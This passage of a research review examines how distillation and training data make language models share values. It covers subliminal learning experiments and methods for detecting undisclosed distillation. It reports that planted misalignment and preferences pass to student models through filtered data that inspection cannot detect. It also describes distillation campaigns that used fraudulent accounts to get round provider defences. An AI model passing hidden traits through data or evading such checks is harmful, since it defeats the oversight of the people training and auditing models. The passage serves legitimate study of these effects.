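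An experiment on political views might need only a small change to the corpus. Judging by Ceron and colleagues' sample, removing left-leaning documents equal to 1.67% of OLMo 3's main corpus would leave equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents. That is much less than the 9.3% that *Alignment Pretraining* removed. Choosing which documents to remove would be harder. The classifier missed about a fifth of the left-leaning documents in a hand-labelled sample. The two sides also often write about different subjects, so the experimenter would need to balance left- and right-leaning text within each subject.

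The experiment that removed text about AI is the closest of those described here to this test for values. It changed something common to most developers' corpora and kept the rest of the training nearly the same. But the researchers reported only how often each model chose the misaligned action, not whether the filtered model agreed less with other developers' models. Because they released their models and questions, anyone could give the same scenarios to other companies' assistants and calculate how closely the answers correlate, without pretraining a new model. The result would be provisional because there is only one seed per model, but it would cost very little compared with the $40,000 for another run.

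## Testing whether distillation carries values

Distillation could explain part of several earlier results. Chat models wrote the documents added in *Alignment Pretraining*, and OpenAI models wrote the replies that Llama and Qwen learned from in *Value Drifts*. To test distillation directly, an experimenter can give a teacher model a known preference and check whether its students acquire it.

### Planting a preference

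The experimenter gives an ordinary model a preference, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). The altered model then does a task unrelated to the preference, such as continuing a list of numbers. A filter removes any output that mentions the preference or breaks the required format. The experimenter trains a student model to reproduce the remaining outputs, then asks the student about the preference.

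A second student, the matched control, learns from an unaltered copy of the teacher. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, define the effect of a planted trait as

Δ(n) = s(student of altered teacher) − s(student of unaltered teacher)

where s is a student's score on the trait and n is the number of training examples.

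The control is necessary because training on thousands of number sequences can change a model's answers to unrelated questions, whatever the teacher prefers. Suppose a model names the tiger as its favourite animal 5% of the time before training, and 15% of the time after training on numbers from a teacher given a preference for tigers. If training on an unaltered teacher's numbers raises the figure from 5% to 13%, the planted preference accounts for only 2 of the 10 percentage points. The two students need the same prompts, filter, number of examples and training settings, and the experimenter should train several of each with different seeds.

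### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy on the filtered numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning and also found it when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the planted trait was misalignment instead of a favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-7B.

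In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on open models because the fine-tuning service for the GPT-4 models is no longer available. They had each teacher write 30,000 number sequences, kept 10,000 after filtering, and trained students with five seeds. The effect reappeared in Qwen2.5-7B, was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B, and was almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B.

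Planted preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than planted preferences for animals. Qwen students of a Trump-loving teacher named Donald Trump in 78% of their replies, compared with about 0.06% for students of the control teacher. Preferences for elephants, dogs and tigers did not transfer. Students of teachers that loved those animals named them less often than control students did.

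The training also changed how Qwen answered. Before training, it refused about 20–25% of questions about politicians, but students of politician-loving teachers refused fewer. In the animal experiments, the share of valid answers fell from about 99% to 50%.

Inspecting the data would not have revealed the preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell numbers generated by a teacher that preferred pandas from numbers generated by the control, and it did barely better than chance.

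### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independently chosen initial weights. They also gave a mathematical reason, simplified below, why starting from the same initial weights should help transfer.

Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and planting the preference changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any given input, the teacher's output then changes by about Jd, where J records how strongly the output responds to each weight. The student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. With a learning rate of η, that step is

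s = η Jᵀ(Jd)

and its dot product with the teacher's change is

s · d = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The dot product can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. The argument holds whatever the input is about, even if it's a list of numbers.

Suppose a model has two weights and a single output, with d = (3, 0) and J = (1, 2). The teacher's output rises by 3, and the student's step is η(3, 6). This step changes both weights, including one that didn't change in the teacher, but its dot product with d is 9η, which is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction.

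A student with different initial weights has a different response, J′. The planted preference contributes η J′ᵀ(Jd) to its step, and the dot product of this contribution with d is η (J′d) · (Jd). If J′ = (−1, 2), the dot product is −9η, so the preference moves the student against d.

The guarantee covers only one small step and doesn't determine the size of the effect. It shows that a shared starting point is enough for some movement towards the teacher, but transfer between unrelated models could still occur for other reasons. If such transfer never occurred, subliminal learning could make models within one family more alike but would explain little of the similarity between competing developers' models.

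### Transfer between different base models

Tang and colleagues found that transfer occurs between models with different initial weights, corpora or architectures, though it is usually weaker. They used models from the PolyPythia and DataDecide suites, but had to retrain two models because the PolyPythia versions labelled as having different initial weights actually had the same ones.

The researchers used base models and fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", completed with the target animal. They trained each student on 10,000 of a teacher's number sequences, then measured the probability the student assigned to the animal as the next word in 50 new sentences.

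They tried many combinations of training settings for every pair of base models. Most combinations might produce no transfer between different models, so averaging over all of them could hide a real effect. They therefore counted exceedances, which are treated students that give an animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of base models, whatever the control's settings.

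Some treated students would beat every control by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the labels marking which runs were controls and recounted, 20,000 times. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 5,806 of 6,000 students beat every control, while 95% of the shuffles gave 258 or fewer. When the two models had different initial weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control, while 95% of the shuffles gave 586 or fewer.

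| Teacher and student | Exceedances | Median gain among exceedances (points) | Dog preference only: exceedances, median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same Pythia model** | 97% | 35.3 | 96%, 49.0 |
| **Same initial weights, different data order** | 47% | 6.0 | 54%, 10.4 |
| **Different initial weights, same data order** | 16% | 1.9 | 28%, 3.3 |
| **Different initial weights and data order** | 19% | 0.8 | 14%, 5.6 |
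| **Pythia and OLMo** | 14% | 2.5 | 14%, 2.5 |

The medians overstate typical transfer because they exclude every student that failed to beat the best control. With different initial weights and data order, about four in five students failed to beat it.

For dogs alone, median transfer falls from 49.0 points for the same model to 5.6 for different Pythia models and 2.5 for Pythia–OLMo pairs. The table shows less transfer between different Pythia models (0.8) than between Pythia and OLMo (2.5) because the Pythia rows combine four animals, while the researchers tested the Pythia–OLMo pairs only on dogs.

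Sharing initial weights clearly helped in Pythia but made no detectable difference in the OLMo models from DataDecide. Among exceedances with different corpora, the median gain was 2.1 points with shared initial weights and 2.5 points without.

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability. The control for the number experiments was imperfect because the altered teachers had been fine-tuned and the control teachers had not.

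A failure to transfer in one direction doesn't rule out transfer in the other, since some models were consistently better teachers than students. A teacher's own preference also didn't fully predict what it would pass on. In a related experiment, teachers learned from documents that described bears as a popular animal. Moving those remarks from the end of each document to the start left the teachers' preference for bears about as strong but greatly reduced its transfer to their students.

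### Sampled text and token probabilities

In the number experiments, students trained only on numbers sampled from the teacher. A student can instead learn from the teacher's token probabilities, which provide much more information per token. The smaller Gemma 2 models learned this way in pretraining.

Tang and colleagues tested this with students that wrote their own continuations of ordinary text. At each position, training reduced the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities:

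Σ_v p_student(v) log [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The control teacher was trained on similar documents that did not mention animals, so it is a more closely matched control than the untuned teachers in the number experiments.

In the main comparison of Pythia models, every student gave the target animal a higher probability than its control did. Students that shared a base model with their teacher had no consistent advantage. In a wider comparison of several model sizes and families, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

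This kind of transfer is easier to explain. A teacher that loves bears may have given "bear" a high probability at the point where the student wrote "stream". The student learns from that probability, even though the text contains nothing for the filter to remove.

Transfer fell sharply when the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded 43 animal names from the calculation. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student were the same model, but almost none passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one. Filtering the text is therefore not enough when the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities.

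### Survey opinions passed on through other tasks

Liu and colleagues tested opinions instead of animals. As teachers, they used the Llama-3.1-8B models they had trained on survey answers. For each combination of their three pairs of groups and five training paths, they chose two teachers, one leaning towards each group. In the political experiment with SFT alone, for example, one teacher was trained on a mixture with 60% Democratic answers and the other on a mixture with 40%.

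Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets. WinoGrande asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. Three small base models then learned to reproduce the answers. The researchers defined the preference gap as

gap = Agr(student of teacher 1) − Agr(student of teacher 2)

where Agr is the agreement score from their main experiments. The two students start from the same model and learn from answers to the same questions, so each serves as the other's control. The design can't show which of the two teachers moved its student more, because neither teacher is neutral.

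| Model | Gap on questions covered in the teachers' opinion training (points) | Gap on other opinion questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B teachers** | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B students** | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| **OLMo-2-1B students** | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B-Base students** | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The average gap was positive for every student model, training path, pair of groups and dataset, though the gap may not have been positive for every individual pair of students.

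The Llama student shares a lineage with its teacher. According to the Llama 3.2 model card, Meta used token probabilities from Llama 3.1 models, including the 8B version, as targets when pretraining the 3B model. So only the Qwen and OLMo students can show transfer between lineages. The OLMo result is the more convincing of the two because its gap was at least as large as the Llama student's.

The Qwen result is much weaker. The questionnaires had 52 to 100 covered questions, so a gap of 1.5 points is about one answer. Liu and colleagues repeated their opinion training with several seeds, but apparently not the distillation, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is noise.

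Another possible explanation is that a student learned its teacher's habit of picking a particular option number, which could look like acquiring an opinion. The earlier test with reversed options suggested that the teachers had partly learned which number to pick. They kept this habit on WinoGrande, where they averaged only 54% correct on two-option questions and chose option 1 between 13% and 95% of the time, depending on the teacher.

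The researchers reply that transfer also occurred with MMLU, whose options have letters, and with GSM8K, which has no options. This makes it unlikely that copying option numbers from WinoGrande explains the whole effect. But the opinion test still used numbered options, and a preference for certain numbers could conceivably pass through other kinds of answer, as a preference for owls can pass through numbers. Testing the students with the options reversed would help, because if the gap changed sign, they would have learned a preference for certain numbers rather than an opinion.

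### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about how unrelated data can carry a preference. One proposal, token entanglement, is that the model's output layer links certain numbers to certain animals, so making a number more likely also makes the linked animal more likely. Researchers later found that preferences still transferred without the linked numbers, and traced the signal to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens.

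In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the prompt about owls shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. The same direction can have different side effects on how different models write numbers, which would explain why transfer between models is difficult. Directions taken from OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

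Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, concentrate on how small effects accumulate. For each response r to a task prompt p, they calculate

G = log P(r | biased system prompt, p) − average log P(r | neutral system prompt, p)

A response has a high G if the biased prompt makes it more likely. At the start of training, G barely predicted the effect of a single example, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. When the researchers sorted examples into ten groups by G and trained a student on each, a group's average G correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far the student had moved after 200 steps. Transfer was much weaker when the teacher and student were different models, possibly because the student did not detect the signal in the teacher's text.

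Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which most of these experiments use. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank training, and only with optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight. But Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model by training all the weights with the simplest optimizer, so neither condition is always necessary.

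They also found that number frequencies alone could produce much of the transfer. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher started with each number. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger assistants, shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the transfer. No single mechanism yet explains all these results.

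### Two teachers and people answering the same prompts

Experiments that plant a preference in a teacher model show that distillation can pass preferences to a student. To measure how much ordinary distillation makes models agree, researchers need teachers without planted preferences. They also need to separate the teacher's effect from that of the subject matter, since two teachers' datasets usually contain different prompts.

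An experimenter could collect 10,000 real user requests and have two assistants from different developers, P and Q, answer all of them. A group of people would answer the same requests without using a chatbot. All three sets of answers would contain the same number of tokens. The experimenter would train several copies of one base model, unrelated to either assistant as far as anyone can tell, on each set, using a different random seed for each copy, and then compare each copy's values with those of P and Q, question by question.

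Suppose the average correlations are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Student learned from | Similarity to P | Similarity to Q |
|---|---|---|
| **P's answers** | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **Q's answers** | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| **People's answers** | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Learning from P instead of Q raises similarity to P by 0.08, which is the effect of having P in particular as the teacher. The corresponding effect for Q is also 0.08.

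A student of Q correlates more strongly with P than a student of people does (0.62 versus 0.58), although it never saw P's answers. A student of P also correlates more strongly with Q than a student of people does (0.60 versus 0.57). Learning from either assistant therefore makes the student slightly more like the other one. If real models behaved this way, distillation could make two developers' models more alike even if the developers used different teachers. Most of the similarity in this example would still need another explanation, because students of people already correlate at 0.58 with P and 0.57 with Q.

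People's answers would differ from the assistants' in both content and wording. To separate their effects, the experimenter could have people rewrite P's answers and P rewrite people's answers, keeping every claim and recommendation. The content carries the values if students still resemble P after learning from its answers in people's words, and the wording carries them if students resemble P after learning from people's answers in P's words. An effect of wording is plausible at least when the teacher and student are the same model, since Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning with paraphrased text.

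The experimenter should train separate students on requests that invite opinions and on requests that don't, such as requests to fix a spreadsheet. Only the requests that don't invite opinions test for hidden transfer.

People don't supply token probabilities, so all of these students would learn from text alone. If P and Q are both open models, an additional comparison between them could measure the effect of learning from probabilities. The main cost would be paying people to write the answers, because the fine-tuning runs are short.

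### From planted preferences to deployed models

Experiments so far have used planted preferences much stronger than the expected differences between two commercial assistants. Liu and colleagues' teachers differed by 62.8 points on the covered questions, and their OLMo students by 5.6, about 9% as much. If transfer is proportional, teachers that differ by 10 points would produce OLMo students that differ by less than 1. Hidden transfer of that size would contribute little to the similarity between developers' models.

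Animal preferences are also a narrow test, but some planted traits are closer to values. Dong and colleagues used a system prompt to make a teacher malicious, then trained students on its filtered answers to an unrelated task. On 300 questions designed to bring out unsafe replies, the students gave such replies 10.7% of the time after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control.

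The amount of data matters for ordinary preferences too. With 1,000 examples, a student often came to favour the wrong animal, such as lions when its teacher preferred tigers. The intended animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of 16 teachers, compared with 14 of 16 when students trained on 40,000 examples. More distinct examples produced a stronger effect even when the researchers held the total amount of training fixed. OLMo 2's SFT mix is far larger than any dataset in these experiments, so small experiments could underestimate what a developer's full dataset transmits. Dong and colleagues also found transfer between model families, though the results were noisier.

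Distillation in practice doesn't usually remove the teacher's opinions from its answers, so a student trained on an assistant's replies about immigration can copy their stance directly. In *Value Drifts*, the choice between two datasets written by OpenAI models changed by 37 points how often Llama was neutral on immigration. Those datasets differed in more than their teachers, but the effect is many times larger than the gaps between Liu and colleagues' students. For models from different developers, the visible content of a teacher's answers therefore probably matters more than any hidden signal.

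Token probabilities transferred preferences between different models more reliably than sampled numbers did, so hidden transfer could matter more when developers distill from probabilities. But developers can usually get only text from a competitor's closed model, so this method is mainly available for their own models or open ones. It is simplest when the two models have compatible tokenizers.

These experiments counted how often a student named an animal, gave an unsafe reply or sided with a group, but none directly measured how similar the student's values were to its teacher's. A student's counts can move towards its teacher's without the two models agreeing on more questions. Liu and colleagues have said they will release their models' stored answers, which would let anyone check whether each student's answers correlate more strongly with its own teacher's than with the opposing teacher's.

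## Detecting undisclosed distillation between released models

Researchers comparing two companies' models usually treat them as independent, but one may have learned from the other's answers, and developers seldom disclose this. If a company trained a model on Claude's output without saying so, a regression on pairs of models would treat that model and Claude as unrelated and attribute their agreement to something else, such as shared web text.

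The best evidence is a developer's own account of its training. Without one, outsiders have to rely on accusations by companies that can see their own usage logs, or on statistical tests of the models.

### Documented ancestry

*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to record a model's ancestry. A model map is a graph whose nodes are the models, datasets, benchmarks, websites and commercial AI services that contributed to a model. Arrows between them show 13 kinds of influence. The kinds most likely to pass on values are data generation (a model writes text for a dataset), preference learning (a model writes or rates candidate responses) and distillation, which the paper defines as training one model to mimic another.

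The researchers mapped 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 distinct dependencies, some of them nine steps from the finished model. Developers may not know about influences that far back. The OLMo 3 team avoided using Llama models directly because of their licence, but its SFT data include prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset. Some of those prompts came from another dataset, Big-Math, for which Llama 3.1 had rewritten them. Anthropic discovered that Claude 4 was repeating Claude 3's hallucinations because the company had accidentally collected Claude 3's output from the web.

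Two developers who never used each other's models may still share a teacher. OpenAI's GPT-4 models were among the most common sources of synthetic training data in the maps. Every family except Mistral 7B depended on closed models somewhere in its ancestry, although some of these dependencies involve only building or scoring benchmarks.

A missing arrow is weak evidence that no influence existed, because developers of closed models disclose much less than developers of open ones. The map for OLMo 3 has 681 nodes, while the one for Claude 4 has 56. Apple reports distilling a small model but doesn't name the teacher. Hong and colleagues also applied the label "distillation" only where a report used the word, so teachers may also appear under the data-generation arrows. An arrow doesn't show whether the model learned from a thousand examples or a million.

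### Public accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic says it identified the developers from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and that industry partners had seen some of the same activity.

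Outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic has a stake in the matter because it competes with the three companies and cites the case to support export controls on chips. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the developers collected Claude's output, but the account doesn't show how much of it went into any particular released model. The evidence is most complete for MiniMax, because Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training.

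Most of the requests concerned reasoning, coding and software tool use, but two of DeepSeek's alleged uses bear on values. In one, Claude graded answers against a rubric, which could pass on its idea of a good response, much as GPT-4o's ratings could have influenced OLMo 2. In the other, Claude wrote replacements for politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its models to avoid those topics. If so, training on Claude's output would have made the models less like Claude on Chinese politics.

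OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek 11 days earlier, in a letter to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. In written testimony to the committee, Yusuf Mahmood said that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation. The accusing companies have separate logs, so their claims support one another to some extent, but the companies share a commercial interest in making them.

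### Identifying a teacher from its student

Statistical tests for distillation don't require access to usage logs. In an early attempt, *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students, each on the output of one of five teachers, and tried to identify each student's teacher. Comparing the wording of students and teachers was barely better than guessing. A classifier that used grammatical patterns (sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun and preposition) was right roughly 50–70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance.

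Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by also using an earlier version of the student. They call this version the reference. For an answer y written by a candidate teacher, the score is

f = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

where ℓ is a model's average negative log-probability per token, R is the reference and S is the student. A high score means that the student finds the answer much more predictable than its earlier version did.

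Suppose an answer by the true teacher has an ℓ of 1.2 under the reference and 0.9 under the student, while an answer by another candidate has 0.8 and 0.7 (invented numbers). If we used only the student's ℓ, we would pick the wrong candidate, because its answer has the lower value. But that answer is easy for any model to predict. Subtracting the student's ℓ from the reference's gives 0.3 for the true teacher and 0.1 for the other candidate, so the higher score correctly identifies the teacher.

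To test the method, the researchers trained four small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on about 1,000 answers from each of three teachers: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They used two sets of prompts, mostly mathematics, and kept the 19 students whose mathematics scores had improved. For each student, they then asked the candidate teachers questions from the prompt set not used to train that student. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students. Likelihood alone, without the reference, never identified Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher.

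The method also worked on seven released models whose teacher is publicly known. DeepSeek made six of them by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its reasoning model, R1, and another team made the seventh, s1.1-32B. For all seven, the method picked R1 as the teacher from ten candidates.

When the researchers removed R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, the method's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. That is worse than guessing, presumably because the students had learned to write long chains of reasoning, which looked more like other candidates' reasoning than like R1's short answers. Companies such as OpenAI hide the full reasoning of some models, so the method could easily fail to identify those models as teachers.

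### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

A researcher can identify a model's teacher from a list of candidates only if the true teacher is on the list. For an undocumented model, the researcher first has to decide whether any of the candidates taught it. Rawat and colleagues used the gap between the two highest average scores, which should be large if the true teacher is present, and set a threshold for it using students whose teachers they knew. They then tested the threshold on other cases, removing the true teacher from the list in half of them so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

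| | Same teachers as in calibration, new student | New teacher |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct decisions** | 82.9% | 60.5% |
| **False detections after removing the true teacher** | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

The last row uses a stricter rule that requires a statistically significant gap and the same top candidate with both sets of prompts. Under this rule, the method detected all 12 students of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning. People investigating undisclosed distillation may well suspect a teacher for which nobody has calibrated the test, so the second column is probably the more realistic guide.

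The researchers tried the method on three cases where the developers haven't disclosed a teacher. In one, Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 between them. With the preview version as the reference, R1 scored far higher than any other candidate teacher. This is the most persuasive of the three cases because the reference is closely related and the dates fit. But among the candidates released by then, R1 was the only reasoning model that showed its full reasoning, which may have raised its rank.

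For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The researchers describe all three results as preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

### When no good reference exists

GPT-OSS has no suitable earlier version, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers, but this is weak evidence that GPT-OSS was distilled from either, because any modern reasoning model would probably predict their reasoning much better than GPT-2 XL does. GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview may also all have learned from o1.

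A reference model can be closely related to the student and still give wrong results. When the student was a version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on GPT-OSS-120B's answers, the method was always right with the instruction-tuned model as the reference and always wrong with the base model. The student had been through Meta's post-training and the base model had not, so the score against the base model mixed the effects of that post-training with those of distillation.

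The researchers also developed a test specific to o1 and its successor o3, which use unusual characters more often than other models. It measures how much the student's advantage over the reference shrinks when plain codes replace those characters. The reduction was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students known to have learned from o1, and at most 0.037 for models with no known connection to it. For GPT-OSS-120B, the reduction was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with GPT-OSS-20B, a far larger difference than the one between the known students and the models with no known connection.

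A reference that had already learned from the same teacher creates the opposite problem, because subtracting its score removes part of the evidence. The method can therefore detect only what a student learned after the reference. The researchers validated it only for students whose final round of SFT used answers from a single teacher. They don't know which model it would identify if one model wrote the answers and another rewrote them. The method also requires the student's token probabilities, so outsiders generally can't use it to check whether a closed model was a student.

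### Shared habits in the use of tools

How models behave as agents, for example when cancelling a customer's flight, provides another kind of evidence. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated customer-service tasks, using two measures. For one of them, Response Pattern Similarity, a judge model rates from 1 to 5 how similar two agents' writing is at the same stage of a task, such as verifying the customer's identity.

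Action Graph Similarity compares what the agents do. It is the average of three percentages:

- how often the agents agree on whether to use an optional tool;
- how similar their habits are from one step to the next, such as checking a record after changing it;
- how similarly they reuse the output of one tool in another.

A tool counts as mandatory for a task if every model that completed the task used it, and the first percentage excludes mandatory tools. For example, every agent that successfully cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, so agreement on that call is not evidence of a shared teacher. Agreement on whether to look up the booking first is better evidence, because that step is optional.

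Pairs of models from the same developer averaged 5.9 points higher on Action Graph Similarity than a pair from different developers, but the comparison covers only three pairs and a random sample of 50 tasks. The two Claude models scored 87.2% and two DeepSeek models 86.7%, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81.1%. In the main results, similarity to Sonnet 4.5 was 78.6% for R1 and 83.0% for Claude Opus 4.1, so the choice of tasks alone can move a score by several points.

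Yang and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing such tasks. For comparison, they used DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs were not in the fine-tuning data.

| Similarity of Qwen to | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude (teacher), Action Graph Similarity** | 0.59 | 0.72 | +0.13 |
| **R1 (comparison), Action Graph Similarity** | 0.64 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
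| **Claude (teacher), simple graph comparison** | 0.42 | 0.65 | +0.23 |
| **R1 (comparison), simple graph comparison** | 0.39 | 0.59 | +0.20 |

On the simple comparison, which counts the edits needed to turn one agent's graph of actions into the other's, Qwen's similarity to R1 rose almost as much as its similarity to Claude. These increases may mostly reflect Qwen's improvement at the tasks. Only Action Graph Similarity distinguished the teacher from the comparison model. The test had one student and one teacher, so it doesn't show how often the measure would identify the wrong teacher.

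Among models from other developers, the reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 was the most similar to Claude on both measures. Its Action Graph Similarity was 82.7%, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.1's. This fits Anthropic's accusation, based on separate evidence, that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on tool use. But the ordinary version of Kimi-K2 scored 77.9%, slightly less than GPT-4.1 at 79.5%. Similar training on public examples of tool use could also give two developers' agents the same habits.

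### From detecting distillation to explaining shared values

Even if a developer admits to training on Claude's answers, distillation may not be the reason its model and Claude have similar values. The model may have had those values before that training, or the answers may have contained few opinions. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic describes concerned coding and tool use, and experiments with planted preferences found that opinions transferred only weakly through unrelated tasks.

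Detecting distillation also requires much less training than changing a student's values seems to. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after a student trained on only 32 examples. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, even students trained on 1,000 examples often came to favour the wrong animal. A test could therefore detect distillation that was too light to affect the student's values.

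A first step would be to measure values before and after the suspected distillation. If T is the suspected teacher and C is another developer's assistant, the gain specific to the teacher is

gain = [sim(after, T) − sim(before, T)] − [sim(after, C) − sim(before, C)]

Suppose the student's correlation with the suspected teacher, T, rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and its correlation with a comparison model, C, rises from 0.58 to 0.66 (invented numbers). The correlation with T rose by only 0.02 more than the correlation with C (0.10 − 0.08), so most of the change made the student more like assistants in general. Either learning from T or the developer's other post-training could have caused that general change. The correlations also need correcting for reliability.

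The models that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1 are a good first test case. One of them was trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is also available, so anyone can ask both models the same questions. The missing control is a copy of that Llama model trained on a different teacher's answers to similar problems.

Researchers could also examine individual sentences, as Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) did for reasoning in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* For each sentence that a distilled model wrote, they calculated the probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled model. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a much higher probability than the original student did. If those two gave it similar probabilities but the distilled model gave it a different one, usually higher, they classified it as boosted by distillation. Applied to answers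 about a carbon tax, this method could help distinguish opinions that a student acquired from its teacher from opinions that the two already shared. The study covered only science and mathematics questions and known teachers, so researchers would first need to test the method on planted opinions.

A stronger test for an undisclosed case such as QwQ-32B would be to retrain the earlier version, QwQ-32B-Preview. An experimenter could train some copies on R1's answers and others on a different model's answers to the same requests, using several amounts of data and several seeds. If only the copies trained on R1's answers moved towards R1's values, and by about as much as QwQ-32B did, distillation would be enough to explain the similarity. It still might not be the actual cause, because Alibaba's other training data could have had the same effect. Alibaba could settle the question by repeating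 its own post-training without any text from R1, if it used any, and measuring how much of the similarity disappeared.

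## Comparing models from separate lineages

The only study design available for closed models such as Claude or GPT-5 is to question many released models and check whether pairs that share a developer, base model, teacher or release period have more similar values than other pairs.

The base of an open model is often on record. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used tags that link fine-tuned models to their parents to reconstruct family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They found that metadata, such as licences and languages, was more similar on average between two models fine-tuned from the same parent than between a model and its parent. If values follow the same pattern, similarity between models with the same base will partly reflect similar fine-tuning. For closed models, outsiders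 usually know only the developer and the release date.

### A regression on pairs of models

If S_ij is the value similarity of models i and j, the regression is

S_ij = β₀ + β₁ Developer_ij + β₂ Base_ij + β₃ Teacher_ij + β₄ Period_ij + u_i + u_j + ε_ij

Developer_ij is 1 if the two models have the same developer and 0 if they don't, and the next three variables are coded the same way. β₁ is how much more similar two models are expected to be if they have the same developer, with the other variables held equal. β₀ is the expected similarity of a pair that shares none of the four attributes.

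The random intercept u_i is how much more or less than average model i agrees with other models. A model that answers erratically has a low u_i, which lowers the predicted similarity of every pair it belongs to. The residual ε_ij is the part of a pair's similarity that the other terms don't explain. Suppose β₀ is 0.50, β₁ is 0.04 and β₄ is 0.03. For two models from the same developer and period, with different bases and teachers and with intercepts of 0.02 and −0.05, the predicted similarity is 0.50 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.54.

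The data can separate β₁ from β₂ only if some pairs share a developer but not a base, and others share a base but not a developer. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade and some of Alibaba's own assistants are both built on Qwen3-8B-Base. Closed models provide very few such pairs, so their developer coefficient combines the effects of shared pretraining, shared post-training and any distillation within the company. If every model in the sample learned from the same web text, the effect of that text is part of β₀, and the regression can't isolate it.

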